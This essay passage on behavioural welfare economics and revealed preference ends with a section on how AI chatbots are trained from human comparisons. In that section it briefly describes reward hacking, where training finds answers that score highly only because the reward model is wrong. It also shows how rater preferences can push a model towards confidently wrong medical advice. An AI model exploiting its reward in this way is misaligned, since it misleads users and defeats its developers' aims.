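This caution may leave many pairs of options unranked. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. If one person had both valuations, the criterion could not rank the mug against $5. Infante and colleagues call it "rather unhelpful". Bernheim and Rangel can answer that it leaves large gaps in the ranking only where people's choices conflict badly. They prove that as the conflicts shrink, their criterion approaches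 the ordinary one.

### Leaving out a frame

An economist can fill some of the gaps by discarding a frame. If he ignores what Nora chooses at the table, the salad ranks unambiguously above the burger, and if he instead ignores what she chose the day before, the burger ranks unambiguously above the salad. Discarding choices can add rankings but never removes one, because fewer choices are left to conflict.

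Some people would trust the earlier choice, because Nora made it before the smell of burgers could sway her. Others would trust the later one, because only a hungry person appreciates what a burger is worth. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices cannot settle this. We could ask her the day before which choice the organiser should respect, but her answer would be one more choice made the day before. We also cannot go by what she chooses most often, because there are several ways of counting, and she may understand her options best in a situation that seldom occurs.

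They would discard a frame if the person misperceived what was on offer, for example because she overlooked an option, forgot a fact or wrongly predicted what would follow from her choice. To identify such mistakes, they are willing to use evidence other than choices. In one of their examples, a man picks *x* when somebody describes the options aloud, and *y* when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we will go by his choice of *x*. A brain scan that revealed damage to his visual system would justify the same conclusion. Often simpler evidence is enough, such as his own statement that he misread something or a quiz that shows he didn't know a crucial fact.

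Bernheim and Rangel had applied the idea to addiction in 2004. They argued that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to predict rewards when an addict encounters things he associates with the drug. They would therefore judge his welfare by the choices he makes when those things are absent, including any precommitments.

On this approach, a mistake is a choice that is made in a suspect frame and conflicts with the person's choices in other frames. Omar's step in front of the London taxi is a mistake because he waits whenever he notices the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel don't have to say, as Gul and Pesendorfer did, that crossing safely was unavailable to him. Nearly all the choices of people with severe dementia may be suspect, so for them Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people without the impairment.

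The method handles the radon case well, because testing what the residents knew would reveal the problem. It helps much less with Nora's dinner, because a hungry woman usually understands what a burger is. Her choice at the table is suspect if she forgets how heavy she will feel afterwards, but someone would have to show that she forgets. An economist who discards her choice just because burgers are unhealthy is applying his own values.

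### The preference behind a mistake

Discarding a mistaken choice loses whatever it might have revealed about the person's aims. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, prefer to keep such choices as evidence. They use bets to find out what a person believes and compare her beliefs with the facts. Then they ask what she must want, given those beliefs, to choose as she does.

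In their main example, a person bets on the next flip of a fair coin. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.45. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.55. Heads is the better bet, with an overall chance of 0.275 against 0.225. Let *p* be the probability she gives to tails. If all she wants is the dollar, she will bet on tails only if

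0.45*p* > 0.55(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* is greater than 0.55. By changing the two winning chances while keeping their sum at 1, an economist can find her exact *p*. Suppose it is 0.5 when she hasn't seen any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails in a row. The coin has no memory, so the last two beliefs are false. She has fallen for the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of heads, tails is due.

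Someone could insist that a gambler who bets on tails after six heads has correct beliefs and just likes making that bet. Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky" and point out that this explanation makes her other choices harder to interpret. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she believes that a streak is likely to end, she evidently prefers blueberries, since she asks for them on the outcome she expects. But if she has special tastes about coins, we can't tell from her requests which berry she prefers.

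They compare two people, Fiona and Giles, who both value a prize at the square root of its size in dollars. Only Fiona believes in the gambler's fallacy. After a coin lands heads six times, each chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if the next flip is tails and one that pays $110 if it is heads. Giles compares 0.5 × √100 = 5 with 0.5 × √110 ≈ 5.2 and takes the $110 ticket. Fiona thinks tails has a 55% chance, so she compares 0.55 × √100 = 5.5 with 0.45 × √110 ≈ 4.7 and takes the $100 ticket. An economist who assumes that she makes no mistakes will think she sometimes prefers a smaller prize at the same odds. If the economist instead infers her belief from her bets and corrects for it, her choices reveal the same preferences as Giles's, and the $110 ticket turns out to have been better for her.

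The person must have no other stake in what she bets on. An investor who will be poor if the market crashes may bet on a crash because she would need the money then, even if she does not expect one. Kőszegi and Rabin also admit that a revealed mistake can have more than one explanation. Suppose a pregnant woman says she wants to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. If she could not imagine the pain beforehand, her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. If she knew what she wanted but could not hold out, her earlier choice is the better guide.

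In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim argues that this problem is general. Suppose that when Omar decides how much to save, he always gives this year's pleasures a weight of 1 and those of every later year a weight of ½. Each January the new year's weight jumps from ½ to 1, so he spends money he had planned to save. Three accounts fit every choice he makes. One is that he really cares about all years equally but feels an irrational pull towards the present, so he saves too little. Another is that his true weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and irrational anxiety about the distant future makes him save too much. The third is that a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer inside him strike a bargain every year.

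Bernheim concludes that economists should judge welfare directly from choices instead of looking for true preferences behind them. This seems too strong in the coin example, because we can compare Fiona's belief with the facts. But there is no comparable fact about how much Omar ought to care about next year, and the objection succeeds in cases like his.

### Cake or death

Critics might object that Kőszegi and Rabin's method needs assumptions that no choice can test, such as that people do not have special tastes about coins. Kőszegi and Rabin answer that the classical method also needs such assumptions, even if nobody ever makes a mistake.

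They imagine a woman who takes cake whenever she can have either cake or a painful death. Her welfare depends on what she gets and also on what else was possible. Writing *u*(*x* | *X*) for her welfare when she gets *x* and the possible outcomes are *X*, suppose that

*u*(death | {death}) > *u*(cake | {cake})

*u*(cake | {cake, death}) > *u*(death | {cake, death})

She always chooses cake because of the second line, but the first line implies that a planner who wants the best for her should impose death. Asking her to choose between a menu with only cake and a menu with only death won't reveal this preference, because both outcomes are possible while she is choosing.

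Nobody believes such a person exists. But to rule her out, economists have to assume that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the menu, or at least not in this way, and they cannot infer this from her choices. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is reasonable in most cases and still consider revealed preference a powerful tool. They want economists to admit that it relies on common sense about what makes people happy, and to be more willing to study that subject directly.

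There are more believable cases. Suppose Nora has to divide $10 between herself and Omar. She would love to have it all, but she can't bear to be the person who leaves him with nothing, so she gives him half. If somebody handed her the $10 without asking, she would be delighted. Yet if we let her pass the decision to someone who is certain to give her everything, she will refuse, because she would still feel responsible. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, show why no choice can bring out her wish. If a function *U*(*X*, *x*) fits all her choices of *x* from menu *X*, then so does

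*U*(*X*, *x*) + *W*(*X*)

whatever *W* may be, because it adds the same amount to every option on the menu. Her choices therefore cannot show which menu she would be better off facing.

### When a computer decides

Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2021 to see whether this matters in practice. 2,800 people completed it, and the main analysis included 2,365 of them. Each participant made seven decisions about dividing money with a partner. In one, they could take $4 and leave the partner nothing, or take $2 and give the partner 50 cents, and 32% chose to share. In another, the selfish option was worth only $2.50 and the alternative was $2 each, and 83% shared. In other rounds, a computer imposed one of these divisions. If such a round counted for payment, the partner was told that the participant had not chosen the division.

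After every round, participants rated how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction they felt about the result. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how much weight participants put on each feeling. They then applied these weights to the feelings participants reported when the computer decided, and converted the results into dollars.

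Participants were better off with a division when the computer picked it than when they picked it themselves, by an average of $1.03 for the selfish divisions and $0.37 for the fairer ones. A planner who imitates people's choices will therefore overestimate how much they gain from having a fair division imposed on them. In this experiment, the planner would overstate the share of people who are better off with it by between 7% and more than 15%, depending on the amounts. When the screen also showed the option the computer hadn't picked, the advantage of not having to choose fell to $0.76 for the selfish divisions and $0.17 for the fairer ones, though the $0.17 could be due to chance.

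Some economists have tried to measure the burden of such decisions by letting people pay to avoid them. Bernheim and colleagues also tested this method, letting many participants take a payment and leave without their partner ever learning there had been anything to share. But leaving felt bad too, and people who chose to leave for $4 benefited less from it than from $4 that the computer assigned to them.

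The results don't favour happiness surveys over choices either. Guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction helped predict what people chose even after the researchers controlled for happiness and overall satisfaction, so people seem to want more than high scores on those two measures. The method is a compromise in which people report their feelings and their choices determine how much each feeling counts.

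Bernheim, who had long defended choice over happiness as a measure of welfare, now thinks economists sometimes need people's reports of their feelings. But the compromise also assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. Omar refuses South African avocados because he thinks buying them is wrong, not to avoid guilt. If participants shared money for a similar reason, the researchers' model would treat their sense of duty as a feeling or as noise. The amounts were also small, and people may feel differently about choosing a pension or a parent's care home.

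### An Einstein in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues think that most of this work relies on a false picture of the mind. They call its method "preference purification", a term from Hausman, who also recommends correcting preferences for flaws such as overconfidence and inattention before using them as evidence of welfare. The economist finds the errors in a person's reasoning and then works out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues object that this treats the person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences about everything, trapped in a psychological shell that only gets in its way. Psychologists have never found such an agent, and economists don't explain how it would arrive at its preferences.

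Suppose a man called Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who advocate "nudges", want the manager to arrange the counter so that customers do better by their own judgement. To do this, she would need to know what Joe would choose if he reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory of every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much healthier the fruit is, but he may still find neither better overall. He can then follow his inclination and take the one in front. His choice would depend on how the food is arranged, as Joe's does, even though he made no error of reasoning. If so, Joe has no hidden preference for the manager to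 discover.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more than she has to is making a mistake by any standard. Fiona's bet is similar, since anyone can check the odds. Their critique is much more damaging when an economist wants to know whether Joe really prefers cake, or whether a mug is really worth $3.12 or $7.12.

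Hausman replied in 2016 that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If Nora misreads a price, we can say that she would have chosen differently had she read it properly, and that is an ordinary claim about Nora. This seems right, but Infante and colleagues' argument also covers cases in which there is nothing to misread, such as the cafeteria. An economist who wants a complete ranking for a cost-benefit analysis needs an answer there too, and Hausman himself doesn't think that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options. So purification can remove errors but may still leave some options unranked.

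Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is less vulnerable to this critique than Kőszegi and Rabin's method, because it does not require a complete ranking. If Joe understands what is on the counter and still takes whatever is in front, the criterion leaves cake and fruit unranked.

### Options instead of welfare

In 2004 Sugden made a more radical proposal, that economists should ask how much opportunity people have, not how well they choose. By this standard it is good for Joe to be able to have either cake or fruit, however he picks between them and whether or not he picks the same one tomorrow. An economist can recommend removing a barrier to trade because doing so lets people make exchanges they are willing to make at the time. She doesn't have to know whether a mug is really worth $3.12 or $7.12 to its owner, as long as he is free to sell it or keep it.

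The standard avoids the problem of inconsistent preferences, but it leaves many practical questions open. The conference organiser can follow Sugden by offering both meals, but if the kitchen can cook only one, the standard doesn't help him choose. Nora may want fewer options, as she did when she booked the restaurant without burgers. The right to block the air vents is an opportunity whether or not the residents know about the radon. Sugden could say that they should also be free to buy a detector. This is a reasonable view about liberty, but a council still doesn't know whether the residents will be better off.

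Bernheim has since defended his approach as a policy of selective deference. He distinguishes what people want for its own sake from what they choose as a means to it. The planner should defer to Nora about how much she values the taste of a burger compared with feeling light afterwards, but should defer to her choice between actual meals only if she understands what each will do for her. This doesn't require her to have a hidden ranking of everything. If she understands both meals and still ranks them differently on different days, Bernheim accepts that her judgements conflict.

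This answers much of the critique by Infante and colleagues, but it makes Bernheim's reason for respecting choice more important. In 2008 he offered three possible reasons: people's choices may be a good guide to their well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices. Discarding uninformed choices fits the first reason best. Under the third, it is less obvious why a planner may ignore a choice Omar made because he didn't know about the radon. Bernheim could borrow Thoma's idea that Omar chose only the flat he thought he was getting, but then the planner has to find out what Omar believed.

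### What Gul and Pesendorfer could accept

Gul and Pesendorfer could accept Bernheim and Rangel's criterion as a summary of what people choose, since it uses only choices and gives the same answers as the standard theory when choices are consistent. They might not need it for Nora's dinner, since their temptation model treats her early choice as a preference between menus. But they would presumably object when an economist uses a brain scan or a quiz to decide which of her choices count, because the scan or quiz would then help determine what her welfare is.

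They could also accept Fiona's bets as evidence, since bets are choices. An economist could use the bets to predict that she will turn down the $110 ticket, or that she will take it once someone explains the odds. But they could not accept that the ticket is better for her while she still refuses it. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that preferences hidden by mistakes may be of no use to someone who only wants to know which institutions people would agree to. But they think most economists also want to help planners who care about people's values, even when people fail to act on those values.

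The cake example creates a different problem for Gul and Pesendorfer, because it applies to their own model of temptation. If Nora prefers a menu with sweets and apples to one with only apples, the model assigns the larger menu higher utility. But she may keep the sweets on the menu only because removing them herself would make her feel weak, and she might be happier if the shop had run out. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare includes nothing beyond her choice, so it gives the shopkeeper no way to ask whether she would be happier without the sweets.

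## Evidence on whether choices are consistent and serve the chooser

Although most examples in this dispute are invented, like the shopkeeper who wonders about Nora's sweets, economists have also studied real people. Some have tested whether a person's choices fit a single ranking, because if they don't, it is unclear what "the option she prefers" refers to. Others have measured how people fare when they give up something they keep choosing. Social media suits this kind of study because people choose it many times a day and can stop for a month at little risk.

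### Twenty-five rounds of blue and red

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested whether the choices of 1,182 adults satisfied GARP. The adults came from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person chose 25 times how to divide points between a blue account and a red one. A line on the screen showed the possible divisions, and the rate of exchange between the accounts changed from round to round. Each account had an even chance of being the one that paid. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid a quarter of a euro for each point in the winning account.

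Such a line works like Nora's budget for coffees and buns, so GARP applies to it. Of the participants, 22.8% never violated GARP. The average score on Afriat's efficiency index was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions.

Interpreting that figure requires knowing how someone choosing at random would score. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who picked a random point on every line. All of them violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. Only about one in twenty scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real people, so most participants did much better than chance. Varian had suggested treating people as utility maximizers if they score above 0.95, and 45.2% of the participants met that standard.

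Choi and colleagues also found that, among households with similar incomes and education, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more wealth. They take this as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. It is only a correlation, but it changed little when they controlled for past income and other likely explanations.

A perfect score doesn't show that someone has chosen well, even by their own standards. Suppose Omar puts all his points in the red account in every round. His choices fit a ranking by red points alone, so he scores 1. But in one round he could have had 100 blue points instead of 50 red ones. Both accounts are equally likely to pay, so he turned down an even chance of 100 points for an even chance of 50.

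To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added to each person's record a copy with the colours swapped. Somebody who cares only about money and odds should be just as happy with the copy. Omar bought 50 red points when 50 blue ones would have cost him half as much, so his choice conflicts with its copy, and the two together score 0.5. Adding the copies lowered the average score for all participants from 0.881 to 0.733. This is a better test of good decisions than GARP alone, but it assumes that nobody prefers red for its own sake. Kőszegi and Rabin needed the same kind of assumption about coins.

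### When nobody knows the odds

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices about how to divide tokens among three accounts. One account had a one-in-three chance of paying. For the other two, people knew only that the chances added up to two-thirds.

Only 20 people were perfectly consistent, but the median person's budgets had to shrink by just 3.6% to remove the inconsistencies. The figure was 3.2% in an otherwise identical experiment where people knew all the odds, so not knowing them all hardly affected consistency. With three accounts, people's choices could also form a cycle without any two of them conflicting, as Nora's three lunches did. This seldom mattered, because everyone who violated GARP also violated WARP, and for all but four people the budget reduction that removed the conflicts between pairs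 also removed the longer cycles.

People's choices fit expected utility theory much less well, and economists need that theory to work out people's beliefs from their bets. Dembo and colleagues scored each person by how far budgets had to shrink before the choices fitted the theory, with all three accounts equally likely to pay. Only 28.6% of people scored above 0.9. One participant nearly always put equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown odds, so that it hardly mattered which of them paid. That is sensible for someone who dislikes unknown odds, but she scored only 0.660 for expected utility, compared with 0.943 for basic consistency. When the researchers scored each person on whichever of two looser theories fitted better, the share above 0.9 rose to 50.0%.

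Savage's method of separating beliefs from preferences was the most promising way to answer Hausman's objection using choices alone, but it works only for people whose bets satisfy his axioms. An economist who applied it to most of these participants would be relying on a theory that their choices violate by at least a tenth of their budget.

### At the supermarket

How consistently people choose in an experiment may not tell us much about how consistently they shop. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two for 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They used two years of records of each customer's spending on meat and vegetables, and had the same people make 22 choices between risky accounts on a screen. The average efficiency scores, which measure consistency, were almost identical, at 0.946 for shopping and 0.941 for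 the experiment. But customers' scores in the experiment were not correlated with their scores for shopping.

This casts doubt on the idea that the scores measure a general ability. However, in a separate experiment with 302 customers, the scores for risky choices, sharing money and buying food were correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.41. People may therefore have some skill that they use in all such tasks but not in the shop.

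The supermarket scores are also less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets but shuffled the shares spent on each good across months. If people were responding to prices, their real records should be more consistent than most of the shuffled ones. In the experiment, 77% of people passed this test at the usual 5% level, but only 23% did for their shopping. Failing it doesn't show that someone shops at random. A customer who spends close to half her budget on meat every month will score well in almost any order, so the test can't distinguish following a rule from paying no attention to prices. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, warned that passing a revealed preference test may show only how undemanding the test is.

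Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, found a much lower average score among 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcodes of everything they bought in 2015. Earlier studies had combined purchases by month and by type of food, and found average scores of 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless kept each day and each product separate, and the average fell to 0.51. They conclude that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets.

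I doubt that the waste is so large. Suppose Nora buys paper towels for 20 kroner on Monday, when soap costs 18, and soap for 20 kroner on Tuesday, when towels cost 18. She has violated WARP, but perhaps she had run out of towels on Monday and soap on Tuesday. Crawford and Pless reply that a household may aim for different levels of satisfaction on different days. That explains why she might spend more before a holiday, but no single ranking of towels and soap fits these two purchases. The price data are also incomplete. A household buys few of its usual products on any one day, so 98% of the prices needed for the comparisons were missing. The researchers filled the gaps with random draws from the prices recorded for the same item at other times. Averaging over 1,000 sets of draws makes the score more stable but does not recover the actual prices.

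Crawford and Pless found that households with more stress and more worries about money made more consistent choices. They suggest that worried people watch prices more closely. If so, a high consistency score may be a sign of a hard life, which is one more reason not to confuse consistency with welfare.

Gul and Pesendorfer can accept all these results, because GARP tests use only choices. If real people had scored no better than the simulated ones, Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare would be of little use, since there would be no stable answer to what anyone would choose. The experiments show that there is a stable answer, at least when people make similar choices one after another. They don't test the concern of Infante and colleagues, who worry about customers taking whichever dessert is in front. Every round of the Dutch experiment used the same kind of screen, so a person whose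 choices depend heavily on how the options are presented could still have scored 1.

### Do people choose what they think will make them happy?

In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) examined whether people choose what they think will make them happier. They gave 2,699 people in the United States hypothetical decisions, such as choosing between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one that pays $140,000 and allows six. Respondents said which job they would take and which they thought would give them a happier life.

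People's answers about what they would choose and what would make them happier agreed 83% of the time on average. When one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier. Their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status also helped explain their choices. Among students, the two answers agreed least often in decisions that resembled important ones in their own lives.

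Judged by their own predictions, which the researchers compared with their choices, these people were not mistaken about happiness. The result counts against the assumption that a choice which lowers happiness must be an error. It also gives some support to Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint that judging people by their happiness imposes an aim on them. But it doesn't show that the predictions were right. In the theory in *Utility and Happiness*, people can value a good mood without knowing what produces one, just as they can value health without knowing what keeps them healthy.

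### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested such a case in the weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked 2,844 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then randomly chose some to do so and checked that they had.

The people who left Facebook spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than the others did and asked for less money to give it up again, 14% less according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*

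Suppose Nora must be paid $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, but reports feeling better without it. An analyst who goes by the payment will say that four weeks of Facebook are worth $100 to her. One who measures welfare by happiness will say that she was wrong about what was good for her. Gul and Pesendorfer would disregard her report. A less strict defender of choice could accept it but add that Nora may also want to follow the news, and the experiment showed that people without Facebook knew less of it.

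A defender of choice will find the lower price harder to set aside, because it also comes from choices. After her month away, Nora asks for $86. She would have refused $90 beforehand, but she would accept it now. She may have discovered that she misses Facebook less than she expected, in which case Bernheim and Rangel could discard her first price as uninformed. Or she may have lost the habit, in which case each price was right when she gave it. The prices alone don't show which explanation is correct. Allcott and colleagues wrote in one summary of the study that even the later valuations implied substantial benefits to users. On these figures, the usual method overstates Facebook's value, but most of the value remains.

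Later experiments found that the gain in mood from leaving is small. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks before the 2020 American election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. An improvement of 0.060 would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. This is too little to show that most users are making a serious mistake. But it also suggests that Facebook does little for people's moods, since those who gave it up felt slightly better on average.

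### Limits people set for themselves

Critics of social media can also make their case from people's behavior, without asking how they feel. In a randomized experiment reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) let some people limit their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. They also paid people to use social media less for a while, and use stayed lower after the payments stopped. They conclude that social media is habit-forming and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of its use.

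Setting a limit is a precommitment, which Gul and Pesendorfer can easily count as a choice. Nora chooses an evening with half an hour of Instagram over one with unlimited Instagram, just as she booked the restaurant without burgers. By their definition, an app that offers such limits makes her better off.

They would have more trouble with another of the experiment's findings, that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. If Omar expects to look at his phone for ten minutes and looks at it for an hour, he won't bother to set a limit. His choice of menu then shows no fear of temptation, although he may need a limit more than Nora does. To discover that need, an economist has to compare Omar's expected phone use with his actual use, and then treat his failure to set a limit as a mistake.

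The 31% figure also depends on favoring Omar's long-run plan over his choices in the moment, since it counts anything he does beyond the plan as a problem. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recommend that governments consider measures to help users act on their long-run preferences. Many users would agree. But Bernheim's point about saving applies here too, since the experiment can't show that Omar's plan deserves more weight than what he chooses in the evening.

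### Paying to stay, and paying for everyone to leave

People who limit their own phone use can't control whether their friends stay online. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students to put a price on leaving a platform for four weeks, in experiments with real money at stake. On average, users needed $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 and $10 for everyone, including themselves, to leave.

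Here is what the average answers about TikTok imply for Nora, if we set her position when nobody uses it at zero.

| | Others use TikTok | Nobody uses TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nora uses it | −$28 | |
| Nora doesn't use it | −$87 | $0 |

Nora stays on TikTok because leaving on her own would make her another $59 worse off. From that choice, the standard calculation counts TikTok as a $59 benefit to her, although its existence leaves her $28 worse off. She chose the better of her two options and made no mistake, just as when she left the shared kitchen dirty.

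Of the social media results, this is the strongest evidence against the usual practice of adding up what individuals would pay, because it relies only on what people would pay. It is a much weaker objection to Gul and Pesendorfer, who could treat the platform like the office canteen. Unlike in the canteen case, however, the students' answers are averages. Some users would object to losing TikTok, so closing it would not be a Pareto improvement, and anyone who recommends closing it has to weigh their losses against the others' gains. Sugden's standard also has a gap here, because students cannot buy the opportunity to leave together, even though each is free to leave.

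Part of the $28 may not reflect Nora's own welfare. She may think TikTok is bad for her classmates and be willing to pay to protect them. In that case, her answer is more like Abigail's preference about the Senate or a contribution to a distant marsh. Separating the two motives would require asking her.

### Clicks and opinions on Twitter

Platforms record users' choices about what to click, like and share, and use them to decide what to show next. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked whether users wanted the posts selected this way. They showed Twitter users posts that the company's algorithm had picked for them, along with the latest posts from the accounts they followed, and asked what they thought of each.

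The algorithm favoured emotional posts, especially ones that expressed anger or attacked the other political side. Users said such posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They generally preferred the algorithm's selection to the latest posts, but not for political posts. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the selection contained less anger and hostility, but perhaps more content that users already agreed with.

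A critic of revealed preference could say that clicks are a poor guide to what people want. Suppose Omar clicks on an insulting post because it makes him angry, and the platform sends him ten more. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that his click reveals only that he preferred opening the post to scrolling past it, not which feed he prefers. To learn that, they would let him choose between two feeds, and they would trust his choice over his answers to a survey.

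This reply is fair. The audit counts more against reading clicks as preferences about feeds than against choice as a standard. But the platform has data on millions of clicks and few choices between feeds. Until somebody offers Omar that choice, his opinion of the posts is better evidence of the feed he wants than his clicks are. The audit also does not settle whether he is worse off. People can feel worse about their opponents without having worse lives, and someone who follows politics out of duty may want to read things that upset him.

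### What evidence could change

Hausman and McPherson treat choices as *evidence* of welfare under certain conditions, and on that view findings about Facebook could weaken the case for trusting people's choices. They would count heavily against it if people who had spent a month away knew that they felt better, had missed nothing they cared about, and still asked for as much money as before to stay off it. The 14% fall in the price they asked points the other way, since people did adjust after trying the alternative, but it also suggests that their earlier choices were partly uninformed.

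Evidence could also go against the critics. If people offered free limits on their phone use had ignored them, and if users had been unwilling to pay to have everyone leave TikTok, there would be much less reason to think that social media use goes against users' own aims. If users turned out to predict their moods correctly and stayed on social media anyway, anyone who explains their choices by mistakes about happiness would have to abandon that explanation.

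No result of this kind can refute Gul and Pesendorfer's definition. An experiment could only show that the definition is inconvenient, for instance because Nora's price changes so often that "what she would choose" has no single answer. Experiments can't refute a definition of welfare as happiness either. Suppose Omar knows he would be a little happier without Instagram, has no trouble sticking to his plans, doesn't care whether others leave, and keeps his account. He is better off with the account by Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, but worse off if welfare is happiness. The two sides agree about everything he does and feels, so an experiment can't settle their disagreement.

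## How AI systems infer preferences from choices, and what the data cannot show

Developers want AI systems to do what people want, but nobody can write that down as a list of instructions. Many developers therefore try to infer it from people's choices, as economists do. In learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs of a system and pick the one they prefer. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm estimates a person's goal from a record of their actions, such as the routes a driver takes.

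### Scoring answers by comparison

Few people can give a paragraph a meaningful mark out of ten, but most can say which of two paragraphs is better. Developers of chatbots collect such comparisons, often from paid raters, and fit a reward model to them. This is a function that gives every possible answer a score. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out the usual rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

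P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance. To find the scores from the choices, one turns the formula round:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If A wins 73% of the comparisons, its score is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0.

Suppose Nora asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Answer A confidently says yes. Answer B warns her that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and tells her to ask a pharmacist. Of 100 raters, 73 don't know about the risk and pick A because it is clearer. The other 27 know about it and pick B. A's fitted score is 1.0 higher than B's, as it would be if A were correct and the 73 raters had checked before choosing it. This illustrates Hausman's point that choices depend on beliefs, since the comparisons don't record what the raters believed.

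The same gap of 1.0 can also come from very different groups of people. Every rater might be nearly indifferent and pick A 73% of the time. Or 73% of raters might always pick A and the other 27% always pick B, in which case a chatbot that gives everyone A will disappoint that 27% every time.

Bradley-Terry scores also do not measure how much a difference between answers matters. If 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap in scores is 4.6, but if 60% prefer the safer of two pieces of medical advice, the gap is only 0.4. The size of the gap adds to an ordinal ranking a measure of how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which is a poor guide to how much better off that answer makes them.

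The scores have no fixed zero either. Rawat explains that adding the same number to the scores of all the answers to a question doesn't change the probability of any choice. A developer therefore can't tell from comparisons whether both answers to Nora's question were good or both were terrible. Bernheim and colleagues found the same limitation in choices from menus.

### From a score to a chatbot

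Developers then use the scores in reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns more reward. They add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without it, training tends to find strange answers that get high scores only because the reward model is wrong about them, which developers call reward hacking. Rawat gives the ideal result of this process:

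new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / *λ*)

where *λ* is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives the two answers about ibuprofen equally often. With *λ* at 0.5, the confident answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the careful one, so Nora gets it 88% of the time. With *λ* at 0.2, she gets it more than 99% of the time. Training can therefore turn a majority of 73% into near unanimity. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot straight from the comparisons. But its inventors derived it from the same formulas, so it has the same weaknesses.

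### Five raters and one ranking

Anyone who fits one set of scores to many raters' choices weighs the raters' preferences against each other. Robbins thought economists should present such weighing as a value judgement. Suppose five raters compare three answers, two at a time. Three rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
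| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | | 2 |

When every pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by total wins, so B ranks first. But three of the five raters prefer A to B, so A would have scored higher than B if the developers had left out C. The group's ranking of A and B depends on which other options are included, even though each rater's choices are consistent.

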